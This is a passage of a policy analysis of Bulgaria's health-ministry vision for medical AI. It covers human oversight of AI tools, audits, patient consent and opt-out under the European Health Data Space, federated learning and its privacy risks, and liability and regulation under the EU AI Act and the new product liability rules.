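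### Co-pilots and autopilots

When an AI agent works as an "autopilot" rather than a "co-pilot", nobody makes a final decision on each document it produces, so there is no doctor's check unless the hospital adds one. The ministry allows for human oversight here but does not describe it. A doctor might read every letter before it goes out, a clerk might check one in fifty afterwards, or a manager might only be able to switch the program off. If staff checked one letter in fifty at random, they would miss about 98% of the wrong ones.

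The difference between the two modes is also less clear than their names suggest. In a footnote, the ministry describes co-pilots as closely connected to the user's data and applications and able to act on the user's behalf. A hospital could therefore buy a "co-pilot" that sends a referral without waiting for approval.

A better rule would divide tasks by the harm a mistake could do. A program could safely send appointment reminders by itself, while a doctor would sign anything that affects treatment, including a list of medicines.

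The vision is also inconsistent about who is responsible. The ethics chapter places professional responsibility on health professionals, but the technology chapter makes the team and organisation using a platform responsible for its use and results. Whatever the law requires, a hospital that expects the individual doctor to take the blame has less reason to pay for the time needed for careful checking.

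### Which remedy answers which failure

The ministry proposes courses, simulation, exams, audits, an ethics council and a way to switch systems off. Each suits a different problem, and most need something the ministry has not specified.

| Failure | Most suitable remedy in the vision | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do not know how AI goes wrong | AI literacy courses | A minimum standard |
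| Doctors accept wrong advice | Simulation and clinical exams | Practice cases with planted AI mistakes |
| Doctors lose skill | Simulation and clinical audits | Regular practice and measurement without AI |
| A program performs badly and nobody notices | Technical and clinical audits | A schedule, and results for each patient group |
| A program is known to be dangerous | Deactivation | A threshold and a named person who decides |
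| Patients or staff complain, or interests conflict | Ethics council | Power to enforce its advice |
| Doctors lack time to check or fear disagreeing | None | Staffing rules and protection for doctors who overrule AI |

Training doctors to use AI is necessary but will not be enough. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training received advice from a language model on six cases. For some of the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Since every doctor in the trial had been trained, it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Other recent work suggests that training may still help doctors get more out of good advice (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*).

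Simulation could go further by letting people practise rejecting a wrong suggestion. The ministry plans simulators for surgery and emergencies, as well as practical exams in which software records each candidate's actions, errors and reaction time. It does not mention testing candidates without AI or with faulty AI advice, but an examiner could easily add both to measure the independent judgement that the ministry wants to protect. For example, a student might diagnose one patient unaided and then receive a confident but wrong AI suggestion about the next.

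Audits matter most for failures that no doctor can see at the bedside. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis alarm from the software company Epic before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that when researchers checked the alarm against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Each doctor saw only a few alerts at a time, so could not have worked out these rates.

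An audit can also reveal unfairness. A widely used American program estimated how ill people were from how much their past care had cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the program picked too few Black patients for extra help. A Bulgarian program trained on the NHIF's payments could underestimate the needs of uninsured people in the same way.

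To detect deskilling, auditors would have to measure doctors' results with and without AI separately, as van de Sande and colleagues recommend. Auditors could also count how often doctors overrule a program, but that number is hard to interpret because a rate near zero may mean that doctors approve everything without looking or that the program is very good. Brief notes from doctors on why they disagreed with the program would help.

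The ethics council would include specialists in ethics, law and clinical practice, as well as patient organisations. It would examine complaints and incidents and could recommend that a hospital stop using a tool. The council is better suited to handling disputes over consent or commercial influence than automation bias, because a patient may never learn that their doctor accepted a wrong answer from a tool, and so may not complain. The ministry also mentions a "national board" for ethical supervision but does not explain whether it is the same body.

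Switching a system off limits harm once somebody has recognised it. The ministry wants systems to switch themselves off when there is danger, which could work if a scanner sends unreadable images. A sepsis alarm that misses patients gives no such signal, so people would have to set the limit for switching it off in advance and compare the audit results with it. Staff must also be able to manage without the program once it is off. The planned backups would help, but if the Polish result is right, doctors may also need regular days without AI to keep in practice.

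## Whether patients must consent to the use of their data

Developers need patients' records to train and test an AI tool, which EU law calls "secondary use" of the data. A hospital then runs the tool on the records of the people it treats, which the law calls "primary use" because the data serve the patient's own care. The Bulgarian Health Ministry would require informed consent before anyone shares data for either purpose.

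Under the European Health Data Space (EHDS), researchers will be able to apply for most kinds of health data from March 2029 without patients' prior consent, and patients who object will have to opt out. The ministry promises to comply strictly with the EHDS, yet it proposes a consent rule that the EHDS will largely forbid and does not mention the right to opt out.

### What the ministry's rule covers

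The rule appears in section 8.3 of the vision, which covers access to anonymised data. The Bulgarian Ministry of Health says that researchers and developers should work in a highly protected environment from which nobody may copy raw records. It also calls for protocols on sharing "statistically anonymised" data internationally. Under these protocols, hospitals would tell patients how their data are processed and obtain their consent.

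The vision does not make clear whether patients would have to consent to all sharing of their data or only to international sharing. Its chapter on legislation supports the narrower reading, since it calls for consent when data move between EU countries or to countries outside the EU. Even this reading conflicts with the EHDS, which covers exchange within the EU. The chapter also mentions "transposing" the EHDS regulation into Bulgarian law, but EU regulations apply directly.

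The ministry also does not say whether patients would consent once to all future research or separately to each project. A single signature at hospital admission would be easy to collect, but few patients would know what they had agreed to.

Like Bulgaria, Portugal's health IT agency blurs the two systems. In a flyer on the EHDS, the agency, SPMS (2025), tells citizens that their data may be used "with their consent".

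### How the opt-out works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327* (2025) requires each country to have a health data access body, an authority that decides who may reuse health data. Universities, companies and public bodies apply to it, explaining which data they need and why. Article 53 lists the permitted purposes, which include research, official statistics, teaching, and training and testing AI. If the access body grants a permit, it collects the data from hospitals and other holders and lets named people analyse them in a secure environment.

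Under Article 71, anyone can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that decision later. The access body must then leave that person's identifiable data out of any permit it approves afterwards, but permits it has already approved are unaffected. DG SANTE's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026), from the European Commission's health department, explains that if people's records disappeared in the middle of a study, the same analysis would give different results on different days, and nobody could check it. A permit can last ten years and be extended once for up to ten more, so the data of someone who opts out after a permit is approved may stay in the study for a long time.

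The opt-out has other limits:

- It does not apply if neither the hospital nor the access body can identify the person in the data. Hospitals need not collect extra personal details just to find people who have opted out.
- Bulgaria may pass a law that lets public health bodies use the data of people who have opted out. They would need a purpose such as public health, policymaking, statistics or research of important public interest, and would have to show that they could not obtain the data another way in time.
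- An opt-out in Bulgaria does not cover records held in another EU country. Nor does it stop uses under separate national laws, such as those on cancer registries, according to Misek, Bencze and colleagues (2026), in *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out*, an EU-funded guideline that is not legally binding.

Some uses are illegal whether or not a patient opts out. Article 54 bans using the data to raise someone's insurance premium, decide on a job offer or advertise products. A company that does so, or tries to re-identify patients, can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

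Private companies can apply on the same terms as universities, and DG SANTE counts their training of medical AI as research if it meets the conditions of Article 53. The ministry's ban on "purely commercial" use of health data therefore could not justify refusing a company just because it hopes to make a profit.

The rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029 for most data, and from 26 March 2031 for genetic and other molecular data, data from clinical trials and research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health. The vision's horizon of 2030 falls between the two dates.

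### Where Bulgaria could keep a consent rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets countries add their own conditions for the use of health data, including consent. According to Recital 52 of the EHDS regulation, part of its explanatory introduction, countries may no longer do this for secondary use under the EHDS, except to protect certain sensitive data more strictly. The table shows what this would mean for Bulgaria.

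| Use of data | Could Bulgaria require prior consent? | EHDS provision |
|---|---|---|
| Most health records, for secondary use through the EHDS | No, once the rules apply in 2029 | Article 71, recital 52 |
| Genetic and other molecular data, wellness apps, biobanks | Probably | Article 51(4) |
| Transfer of personal data outside the EU | Probably | Article 90 |
| Research outside the EHDS | Yes, within the limits of the GDPR | Recital 52 |
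| Treatment of the patient through EHDS services | Probably not, but patients can restrict access | Articles 8, 10 and 11 |
| Moving data from a wellness app to a medical record | The EHDS already requires it | Article 48 |

The second row, on sensitive data, is uncertain because Article 51(4) allows "stricter measures" without mentioning consent. Recital 52 presents these measures as an exception to its ban on national consent rules, which suggests they can include a consent rule. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. A consent rule for genetic data would also fit the ministry's caution about genomics, and it would be much easier to apply than a "global consensus".

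Until March 2029, the EHDS does not stop Bulgaria from requiring consent for all secondary use. A hospital that trained an AI tool with a company next year would follow the GDPR and Bulgarian law. The ministry could therefore require consent for its first pilots, but it would need to change that rule for most data before 2030, the vision's target year.

Requiring consent to use data in a patient's own care (primary use) could be dangerous. If doctors needed consent to open the record of an unconscious patient, they might not learn in time that the patient was allergic to penicillin. Under the EHDS, doctors will have access to the relevant records of people they are treating. Patients will be able to hide all or part of a record, but countries may let doctors see hidden data in a life-threatening emergency. Bulgaria may also let patients opt out of access through the EHDS completely, with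 or without an emergency exception. These rules take effect in 2029 for patient summaries and prescriptions, and in 2031 for scans, test results and discharge letters.

### The case for each system

The main argument for consent is that people should control what others do with intimate facts about them. A patient who tells a psychiatrist about a suicide attempt in order to get treatment may never imagine that a software company could later analyse the notes. An opt-out scheme includes people who have never heard of it, and their inclusion is hard to describe as a choice.

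Trust also matters, and a fifth of respondents in the Trend poll did not trust the Health Ministry at all. Patients who fear that the state will pass on their records could avoid care or withhold information from their doctor, which would harm both their treatment and the quality of the data. Asking for their consent first might reassure them.

The case for an opt-out is that research needs complete data. If a disease affects one person in 100,000, about 65 people in Bulgaria have it. If 40% of them consented, researchers would have 26 records, probably too few to train or test anything useful. While the EU was still negotiating the law, some in the health and drug industries opposed even an opt-out, warning that it could cause "scientific damage", according to Citeline's *EU Health Data Access Proposal Should Not Include Opt-Out Model, Pharma Says*.

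Which patients are missing also matters, because they may differ from those who remain. Suppose a hospital has 500 younger patients, of whom 2% have a disease, and 500 older ones, of whom 10% have it. The true rate across both groups is 6%. The table uses invented participation rates to show what researchers would find.

| Who is in the data | Younger patients | Older patients | Share with the disease |
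|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 500 | 6.0% |
| Consent: 60% of younger and 20% of older patients agree | 300 | 100 | 4.0% |
| Consent: 40% of each group agree | 200 | 200 | 6.0% |
| Opt-out: 10% of younger and 4% of older patients leave | 450 | 480 | 6.1% |

The same number of people take part in the second and third rows, but only the second row gives a wrong answer. Low participation does the most damage when some groups take part less than others. Researchers can correct for a difference in age, which they know, but not for a difference they haven't recorded, such as distrust of the state. An AI tool trained on the second group's data would also have few examples of older patients, who are the most likely to be ill.

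There are no participation rates from the EHDS yet, because nobody can use its opt-out before 2029. It is also unclear how many Bulgarians would consent if a hospital asked them. The nearest local figure is the 2% of the population who actively used the eZdrave portal. This is a poor measure of people's willingness to share data, because logging in required an electronic signature. But it suggests that a consent system relying on the portal would collect very few records.

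The same obstacle would make an online opt-out unfair, because a villager without an electronic signature would have no easy way to use it. Article 71 requires an "accessible and easily understandable" mechanism, so Bulgaria should also let people opt out on paper or through their general practitioner. Bulgaria must also explain the benefits and drawbacks of opting out. Patient advocates writing in *Opt-out from secondary use under the EHDS Regulation* (2025), a position paper from the European biobank network BBMRI-ERIC, would like countries to implement the right in similar ways.

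For most records, the opt-out is better than requiring consent if people hear about it and can use it easily. The case for requiring consent is stronger for genetic data, because they also reveal facts about a person's relatives.

### Anonymised and pseudonymised data

The ministry promises in its introduction to anonymise the data used to train AI, but elsewhere it also allows pseudonymised data, which the law treats differently.

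To pseudonymise a record, a hospital replaces the patient's name and personal number with a code such as P-4821. Anyone with the key that links codes to patients can still identify the patient, so the GDPR and the opt-out both apply. Data are anonymised only if nobody can reasonably identify the person. The GDPR and the opt-out then stop applying, and the patient can no longer withdraw.

Removing names is often not enough to make patient data anonymous. DG SANTE gives the example of a registry entry for a patient with a particular rare disease, in a particular age group and municipality. In a Bulgarian village, neighbours might recognise that patient. Making the entry anonymous could mean replacing the village with a region and the exact diagnosis with a broader one, which would make the entry less useful for research.

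AI developers often need pseudonymised data. To train a program to recognise which mammograms came before a cancer, for example, developers need a woman's scan from one hospital linked to her diagnosis at another two years later. The hospitals could send her insurance number to the access body, which would match the records and replace the number with a code. The developers would know that both records belonged to the same woman but would not be told who she was. Under Article 66, the access body must provide anonymised data unless the applicant shows that they would not be enough, and developers never receive the key that links codes to patients.

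The ministry's plan to ask for consent before sharing "anonymised" data is puzzling, because EU law does not require consent to share data that really are anonymous. If the ministry means pseudonymised data, it should say so, because patients would be agreeing to a greater risk.

### Two places to train a model

The ministry describes two technical arrangements but does not explain how they fit together. In its chapter on technology, it wants a protected environment that stores data from the NHIS, hospitals, emergency centres, laboratories and registries in a common format. In section 8.3, it describes federated learning, in which hospitals would keep their data locally and share only "parameters of the models".

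In a pooled environment, researchers can match a patient's records from different hospitals, spot errors and test several models on the same data. Article 73 limits entry to people named in the permit and requires logs of what they do. They may download only results that contain no personal data, and the access body checks each download. The main drawback is that one successful attack could expose many people's data.

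With federated learning, the records never leave the hospital. But researchers cannot easily link a patient's records from a clinic in Vidin with those from a surgeon in Sofia. Every hospital also needs suitable computers and staff, and the hospitals must all keep their records in the same format.

The ministry may intend the pooled environment for research in Bulgaria and federated learning for projects with other countries. If so, it is unclear what patients would be consenting to in the international projects, since their records would stay where they were. Once the EHDS rules apply, a Bulgarian hospital also could not insist on sharing only parameters. If the access body grants a permit for the hospital's records, the hospital must supply them and risks daily fines if it deliberately withholds them.

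As a compromise, Article 72 of the EHDS allows Bulgaria to designate a well-equipped hospital as a "trusted health data holder", which would provide access to its data through its own secure environment. Large university hospitals are most likely to qualify.

### How federated averaging works

In the simplest form of federated learning, a coordinator sends the same model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own records and returns the new parameters, the internal numbers that determine the model's answers. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to hospitals with more records, and sends the result back for another round.

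Suppose three hospitals return these values for one parameter:

| Hospital | Records | Value returned | Records × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.5 | 1,500 |
| C | 6,000 | 0.6 | 3,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 5,300 |

The new value is 5,300 divided by 10,000, or 0.53. A simple average would be about 0.43. All three hospitals start the next round from 0.53. The coordinator does the same calculation for every other parameter, and there may be millions of them.

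Hospital A has little influence on the average. If it had returned 0 instead of 0.2, the average would have fallen only to 0.51. Giving A so little influence makes sense if its value differs by chance, but A may be a small municipal hospital with older patients and an older scanner. The shared model could then work badly there even if it did well on average.

### Why parameters can reveal patients

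Hospitals calculate parameters from medical records, and someone who sees the parameters can sometimes work out what was in the records. For example, a very simple model might have one parameter, the average result of a blood test. A hospital with nine patients returns 5.0, so their results add up to 45. It then adds a tenth patient and returns 5.4, so the total is now 54. Anyone who saw both averages and knew the number of patients could work out that the new patient's result was 9.

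Real models combine information from many patients in complex ways, which makes recovering one patient's data harder but not always impossible. An attacker who sees one hospital's model updates may be able to reconstruct part of a scan, especially if the hospital trained on only a few images at a time. A language model may memorise an unusual sentence from a discharge letter. Models also tend to fit the records they were trained on better than new ones, so someone who already has a person's record may be able to tell whether it was in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with HIV, finding that the record was included would reveal the person's diagnosis.

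One defence hides each hospital's contribution from the coordinator. In the example above, the hospitals could agree to add random numbers that cancel out, such as +70, −20 and −50, to their true figures. They would then send 270, 1,480 and 3,550, which also total 5,300. The finished model may still reveal something about the patients, so hospitals can also add a little random noise that does not cancel out. More noise protects patients better but makes the model less accurate.

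The ministry mentions neither the risk nor these defences. It should not assume that a model's parameters are anonymous. Before letting researchers take a trained model out of a secure environment, an access body would have to check whether the model contained personal data.

### What the national system can supply

The NHIS holds 520 million documents, about 80 for each inhabitant, including test results and vaccination records. Its central registries and shared code lists should make it easier to combine records from different places.

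The National Health Information System's older records are less complete. In September 2025, technicians were still moving children's past vaccinations into it from the National Health Insurance Fund's system and hoped to finish that month, according to the National Health Information System (2025). A program that searched for unvaccinated children before the transfer was complete could have flagged many who had already been vaccinated. In November, Valentin Mundrov, then electronic governance minister, expected that people would not be able to see their parents' records in their own eZdrave profiles until the following year (National Health Information System (2025)).

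The ministry complains that data are scattered, but it gives no error rates and does not say which records are missing. The way the NHIF pays hospitals could also distort the records. If a hospital's income depends on which treatment package it reports, the recorded diagnosis may reflect what the NHIF will pay for as well as what was wrong with the patient. A model trained on such records could learn patterns created by the payment rules as well as medical ones.

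The ministry could check a random sample of records against patients' original files before anyone trains a model on them. The EHDS will introduce a quality label that describes how complete, accurate and representative a dataset is. The label will be compulsory if public money specifically funded the data collection, but DG SANTE says a hospital's ordinary treatment records will not need one.

Bulgaria's e-health strategy calls for preparing the NHIS for secondary use by 2030, a year after the EHDS deadline for most data. The vision does not mention a health data access body, and it is unclear which institution will take that role. By 26 March 2027, Bulgaria must tell the Commission which organisation will be its contact point for cross-border requests, and an access body must be ready to receive applications two years later.

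### Protecting hospitals from attack

A few days before it announced the vision, the Health Ministry said it had begun connecting regional and university hospitals to the national cybersecurity system, BTA reported. The vision would treat health care as critical infrastructure. It calls for encryption, control over who can open records, checks of access logs and protection against attacks, all built in from the start.

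Bulgaria needs these measures however it trains its models. Federated learning would avoid creating another large store of records, but the NHIS is already one, and hospitals would still hold their own files.

Federated learning also gives attackers a way to damage the model. If someone hacked Hospital A in the example and changed its value from 0.2 to 50, the shared average would jump from 0.53 to 5.51, even though A has only a tenth of the records. A coordinator who could see each hospital's value would probably notice. If the hospitals hid their values to protect patients, the coordinator would see only a strange total and not know which hospital caused it.

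Small hospitals may need as much protection as large ones before they join. BTA's report on the cybersecurity programme mentions only regional and university hospitals, not municipal ones, which the ministry also hopes AI will help.

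## What EU law requires and who answers for harm

The Bulgarian Ministry of Health's vision lists the AI Act among the EU laws about to apply in Bulgaria. Five months after the vision appeared, the EU postponed the Act's strictest duties for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Until then, patients will depend mainly on the EU's older rules for medical devices and on Bulgarian law on negligence.

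The ministry speaks of "transposing" the AI Act and the EHDS, although both are regulations, which apply directly. Bulgaria must still set the penalties for breaching the AI Act and name the authorities that enforce it.

### When medical software is high-risk

A program is a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four classes, from I (the lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Makers of class I software generally assess it themselves. From class IIa upwards, an independent certifier approved by a national authority (a "notified body") must also assess the product. The maker then adds the CE mark, which declares that the product meets EU rules, and can sell the product throughout the EU.

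Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm.

The AI Act uses the same dividing line. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that tracks the Act, the high-risk rules cover AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product rules already require an outside assessment. The Act also lists uses that are high-risk even if the software is not a medical device, such as sorting emergency calls and deciding who is eligible for public health services.

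The ministry treats clinical platforms as a single high-risk group. That is usually right, but EU law classifies each system separately, and some software that sounds administrative is also high-risk.

| Use proposed in the vision | Position under the device rules | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking suspicious spots on scans | Class IIa or higher | Yes |
| Sepsis alarm | Class IIa or higher | Yes |
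| Sorting emergency calls by urgency | Depends on the product | Yes, as a listed use |
| Deciding on a treatment's "prior authorisation" for the NHIF | Usually not a device | Probably, as a listed use |
| Drafting a discharge letter from a doctor's notes | Usually not a device | Usually not |
| Forecasting free beds | Not a device | Usually not |

A program that picks disability rulings for review, as in the bill the ombudsman opposed, might also be on the list, because it could affect public benefits. But a university hospital that builds a scan reader only for its own patients may not need a notified body if it meets certain conditions. Its program could then fall outside the high-risk category, even though it does the same job as a commercial one.

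One CE mark will cover both the AI Act and the medical device rules, and the notified body will check the AI Act's requirements during its device assessment. But the mark may guarantee less than a hospital expects. Some software that makers assessed themselves under the previous device rules can stay on sale until the end of 2028 without a notified body's certificate, provided the makers applied for one in time. Hospitals should therefore ask for the certificate as well as check for the mark.

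### The timetable after the digital omnibus

The postponement came in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, to give the EU time to prepare technical standards and other support, according to The Sofia Globe's *European Parliament approves AI Act amendments, ‘nudifier’ ban* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The table combines The Sofia Globe's dates with those from the law firm Cooley.

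| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national "regulatory sandbox" for supervised testing | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as sorting emergency calls | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
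| Duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus clarifies a grace period for products already on the market, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If a maker has put at least one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore buy a scan reader in 2029 that the high-risk rules do not cover. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, but it is unclear whether a Bulgarian municipal hospital, which operates as a company, counts as a public authority.

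In December 2025 the European Commission proposed another reform, which would simplify the rules for medical devices and stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying to them directly. The Commission would have to add any such requirements through the device rules. CPME, the European doctors' committee, opposes this change. The proposal still appears to be awaiting agreement between the Parliament and the member states. The omnibus itself includes a mechanism for relief in particular sectors, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, so device makers' duties may yet become lighter.

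Without waiting for the EU, the Bulgarian ministry could ask state hospitals to write the most useful duties, such as keeping records of what the software showed, into their purchase contracts.

### A missed tumour

Suppose that in March 2027 a municipal hospital buys new CE-marked software that flags suspicious chest X-rays. In May, a 62-year-old man comes in with a cough. The software flags nothing on his X-ray, and the hospital's only radiologist reads it as clear. In July 2028, doctors in Sofia find that he has lung cancer that has spread, and they see a small shadow on the 2027 X-ray.

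The AI Act's duties for medical devices start a month later, so the maker's obligations come from the device rules. The maker must have clinical evidence that the software works, state the software's purpose and limits in the instructions, and monitor it after sale. The maker must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning of them.

It is less clear whether this miss is such an incident. If the instructions say that the software finds 90 of every 100 tumours of this size, 10 misses are normal. If it found only 70 of 100 at this hospital, perhaps because of an old X-ray machine, something would be wrong. One case cannot show which is true, so the hospital would have to compare the software's results with later diagnoses. A small hospital may need years to collect enough cases.

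The hospital must use the software for its stated purpose and follow the instructions. If the instructions excluded its type of X-ray machine, much of the blame would move from the maker to the hospital. When the AI Act's duties apply, a hospital will also have to:

- put trained people with real authority in charge of oversight
- monitor the system and stop using it if it appears dangerous
- tell the maker and the authorities about serious problems
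- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months

Six months would be too short in this case, since the diagnosis came 14 months after the scan. Hospitals would do better to keep the software's version number and its result for as long as they keep the X-ray.

Under the AI Act, the hospital has the duties of a deployer (the organisation using the system), and the radiologist has no separate duties. Bulgarian health law requires doctors to work to accepted medical standards, whatever software they use. The radiologist would be at fault if a competent colleague, reading the scan in the same conditions, would have seen the shadow. The software's failure to flag the shadow would be a weak excuse. But a shadow that is obvious to someone who knows about the cancer may have been easy to miss in May 2027, so the missed tumour does not by itself prove negligence.

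### What the patient must be told

EU law does not clearly require anyone to tell this man that software helped to read his X-ray. Investor.bg reported that since August 2026 people must be told when they are communicating with AI, but he never communicated with the program. The AI Act will also require organisations to tell people when AI helps to make decisions about them, but only for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself. Software that reads scans counts as high-risk because of the rules on medical devices, not because it is on that list, so this duty does not cover it. Data protection law requires the hospital to explain how it uses his data, but the explanation might or might not mention the software.

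The ministry would go further, writing that respect for patients' dignity includes telling them when AI is used in their care and respecting their preferences. It does not specify whether the hospital must tell them before the scan or whether they could insist on a reading without AI. The option to refuse matters if a hospital uses the software on every image. Hospitals could cheaply make the promise clear by adding a sentence to the appointment form, with a way to ask for a reading by a doctor alone.

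The ministry also proposes standard protocols for communicating about errors. They would set out who tells the patient about an incident, when and how, and how to explain the software's part in it and the doctor's. They would also set out who takes responsibility and what the hospital does to correct the problem. This is useful because incident reporting under the device rules mainly serves makers, hospitals and authorities. Without such protocols, a patient may learn about the shadow only if a later doctor happens to mention it.

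But the protocols should not create another incident report. The AI Act already spares makers of medical devices from reporting most incidents twice. A Bulgarian hospital could fill in the existing report for the medicines agency, which supervises medical devices, and use the new protocol for its conversation with the patient.

### Two routes to compensation

The AI Act gives the man a right to complain to an authority but no right to damages. He can sue the hospital for negligence, the maker for a defective product, or both.

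| | Negligence | Defective product |
|---|---|---|
| Who would pay | Usually the hospital or its insurer | The maker, or the importer if the maker is outside the EU |
| What he must prove | Care below the proper standard, harm, and a link between them | A defect, harm, and a link between them |
| Whether carelessness matters | Yes, though the law presumes fault once he proves the rest | No |
| Main difficulty | Showing that a competent radiologist would have seen the shadow | Showing that a miss was more than normal error |

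Under Bulgarian law, a hospital is liable for harm its staff cause in their work, and it must insure its medical staff. The EU has no special rules on negligence involving AI, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

On either route, he can recover only for harm the delay caused. If the cancer was already incurable in May 2027, an earlier diagnosis might have changed little. If surgeons could still have removed it at that point, the claim would be much larger.

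The new Product Liability Directive makes the second route easier. It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software, so lawyers disagreed about whether a program was a "product". The new one expressly includes software and AI. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link, or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely. The maker can try to disprove these presumptions.

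The maker also owes the patient no less if the radiologist made a mistake too. This matters for medical AI because a doctor usually makes the final decision. The patient could claim the full amount from the maker, which might then try to recover part of it from the hospital.

The maker would probably argue that its software was only an aid, that the instructions gave its error rate and that a doctor read the scan. A court would have to decide how safe the public can expect the software to be, including when doctors use it in foreseeable ways. Experiments suggest that doctors look less carefully at scans a tool has not marked, so a maker can hardly rely on the doctor to catch every error. No court has yet ruled on this argument under the new directive.

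The ministry makes a platform's users responsible for its results but does not mention the maker. Hospitals that take this literally might accept contracts that leave them with the whole cost of a defect. Such a contract could affect how the hospital and the maker divide that cost, but it could not remove the patient's claim against the maker.

### Bulgaria's deadline for the liability directive

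Bulgaria must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The new rules cover products that makers put on the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still apply to older ones. Hospitals may therefore use similar programs under different liability rules for years.

It is unclear how far Bulgaria has got with new product liability rules. In September 2026 the minister of innovation and digital transformation, Ivan Vasilev, listed bills that should reach parliament by the end of the year. According to News.bg, they covered AI, digital identity, electronic governance and other subjects, but not product liability. There may still be a product liability bill, because the current rules are in the Consumer Protection Act, which another ministry is responsible for.

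If Bulgaria misses the deadline, the man in the example could have trouble using the new rules, because people generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Bulgarian judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and he might be able to sue the state for losses caused by its delay. Both options are slower and less certain than relying on a Bulgarian statute.

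In its chapter on legislation, the ministry refers to transposing two regulations, which do not need it, and asks that the result include "mechanisms for compensation". The liability directive does need transposing and would provide such a mechanism, but the ministry mentions it only in the introduction.

### The validation platform and the shared test environment

The national testing platform that the ministry recommends could test the X-ray software on images from old machines in Vidin or Kardzhali. A CE mark does not offer that check, since a notified body may have approved the software on evidence from large foreign hospitals.

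But the ministry writes that "every" product will go through such testing. If this means that nobody may sell or use a CE-marked device in Bulgaria without national approval, the requirement would probably break EU law, which stops member states from restricting devices that meet the common rules. The ministry could avoid this by making the tests a condition of public funding, or by letting hospitals ask for the results when they choose between products. The conditions would have to treat Bulgarian and foreign makers equally.

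The ministry also wants the platform to be a starting point for the regulatory process, which is less promising. If the platform repeated the notified body's checks on documents and risk management, makers would pay twice for the same work, and some might decide not to sell in so small a market. The platform would be more useful if it helped small Bulgarian firms prepare their evidence before they go to a notified body.

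The "shared test environment", in which universities, hospitals and companies would try out products in real clinics, is a separate proposal. It could let a small developer test its software in several hospitals without negotiating with each one. But the device rules already require studies that test an unapproved device on patients to have an ethics review, an application or notification to the national authority, and normally the patients' informed consent. A ministry programme could help developers with these steps but could not replace them.

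It would also overlap with the regulatory sandbox that the AI Act requires Bulgaria to have by August 2027. In a sandbox, developers test a system under an authority's guidance. The authority does not fine them if they follow that guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any harm they cause. The ministry does not mention the sandbox requirement, though a health section within the national sandbox would be an obvious way to meet both aims.

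A plan for an AI regulatory laboratory already exists. BTA's *Bulgaria Still Lacks Oversight of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that the Ministry of Electronic Governance asked for €213,520 to fund the laboratory and train officials, but the Finance Ministry rated the project a low priority. Two separate test schemes would make little sense if the state is reluctant to pay for one.

### Which Bulgarian authorities have a role

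The AI Act requires three kinds of national authority. Market surveillance authorities check products and act against unsafe ones. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the bodies that assess products. Fundamental rights bodies can demand documents about systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, so a medical chatbot could come under both the Commission and a national authority.

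Bulgaria has named only the rights bodies. In June 2025 the government chose seven: the ombudsman, the Central Election Commission, and the authorities that deal with discrimination, data protection, consumers, children and labour. The Future of Life Institute counts nine on the Commission's list, and it is unclear why the numbers differ. None of the seven is a health regulator. Their power to demand documents would not cover the X-ray software but would probably cover a program that sorts emergency calls.

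EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the other two kinds of authority, notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities. In early 2026, BTA reported that Bulgaria's Electronic Governance Ministry had drafted a decision making the Bulgarian Accreditation Service the notifying authority but had not yet sent it to the government. The ministry had also drafted a decision on market surveillance, but had not settled which authorities would do the work. By 17 June 2026, Bulgaria was one of six EU countries that had named neither kind of authority, according to the Future of Life Institute, while nine had named both. The European Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that miss the deadline for naming market surveillance authorities.

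Two bills could fill the gap. In early September 2026, Vasilev told a parliamentary committee that work on the government's AI law was almost finished and that public consultation would follow. Later that month, a group of MPs including Bozhidar Bozhanov introduced their own bill, according to the news agency Focus. Their bill would put the innovation minister in charge of AI policy, assisted by a national coordinator, and introduce supervision and fines. Neither bill appears to have become law.

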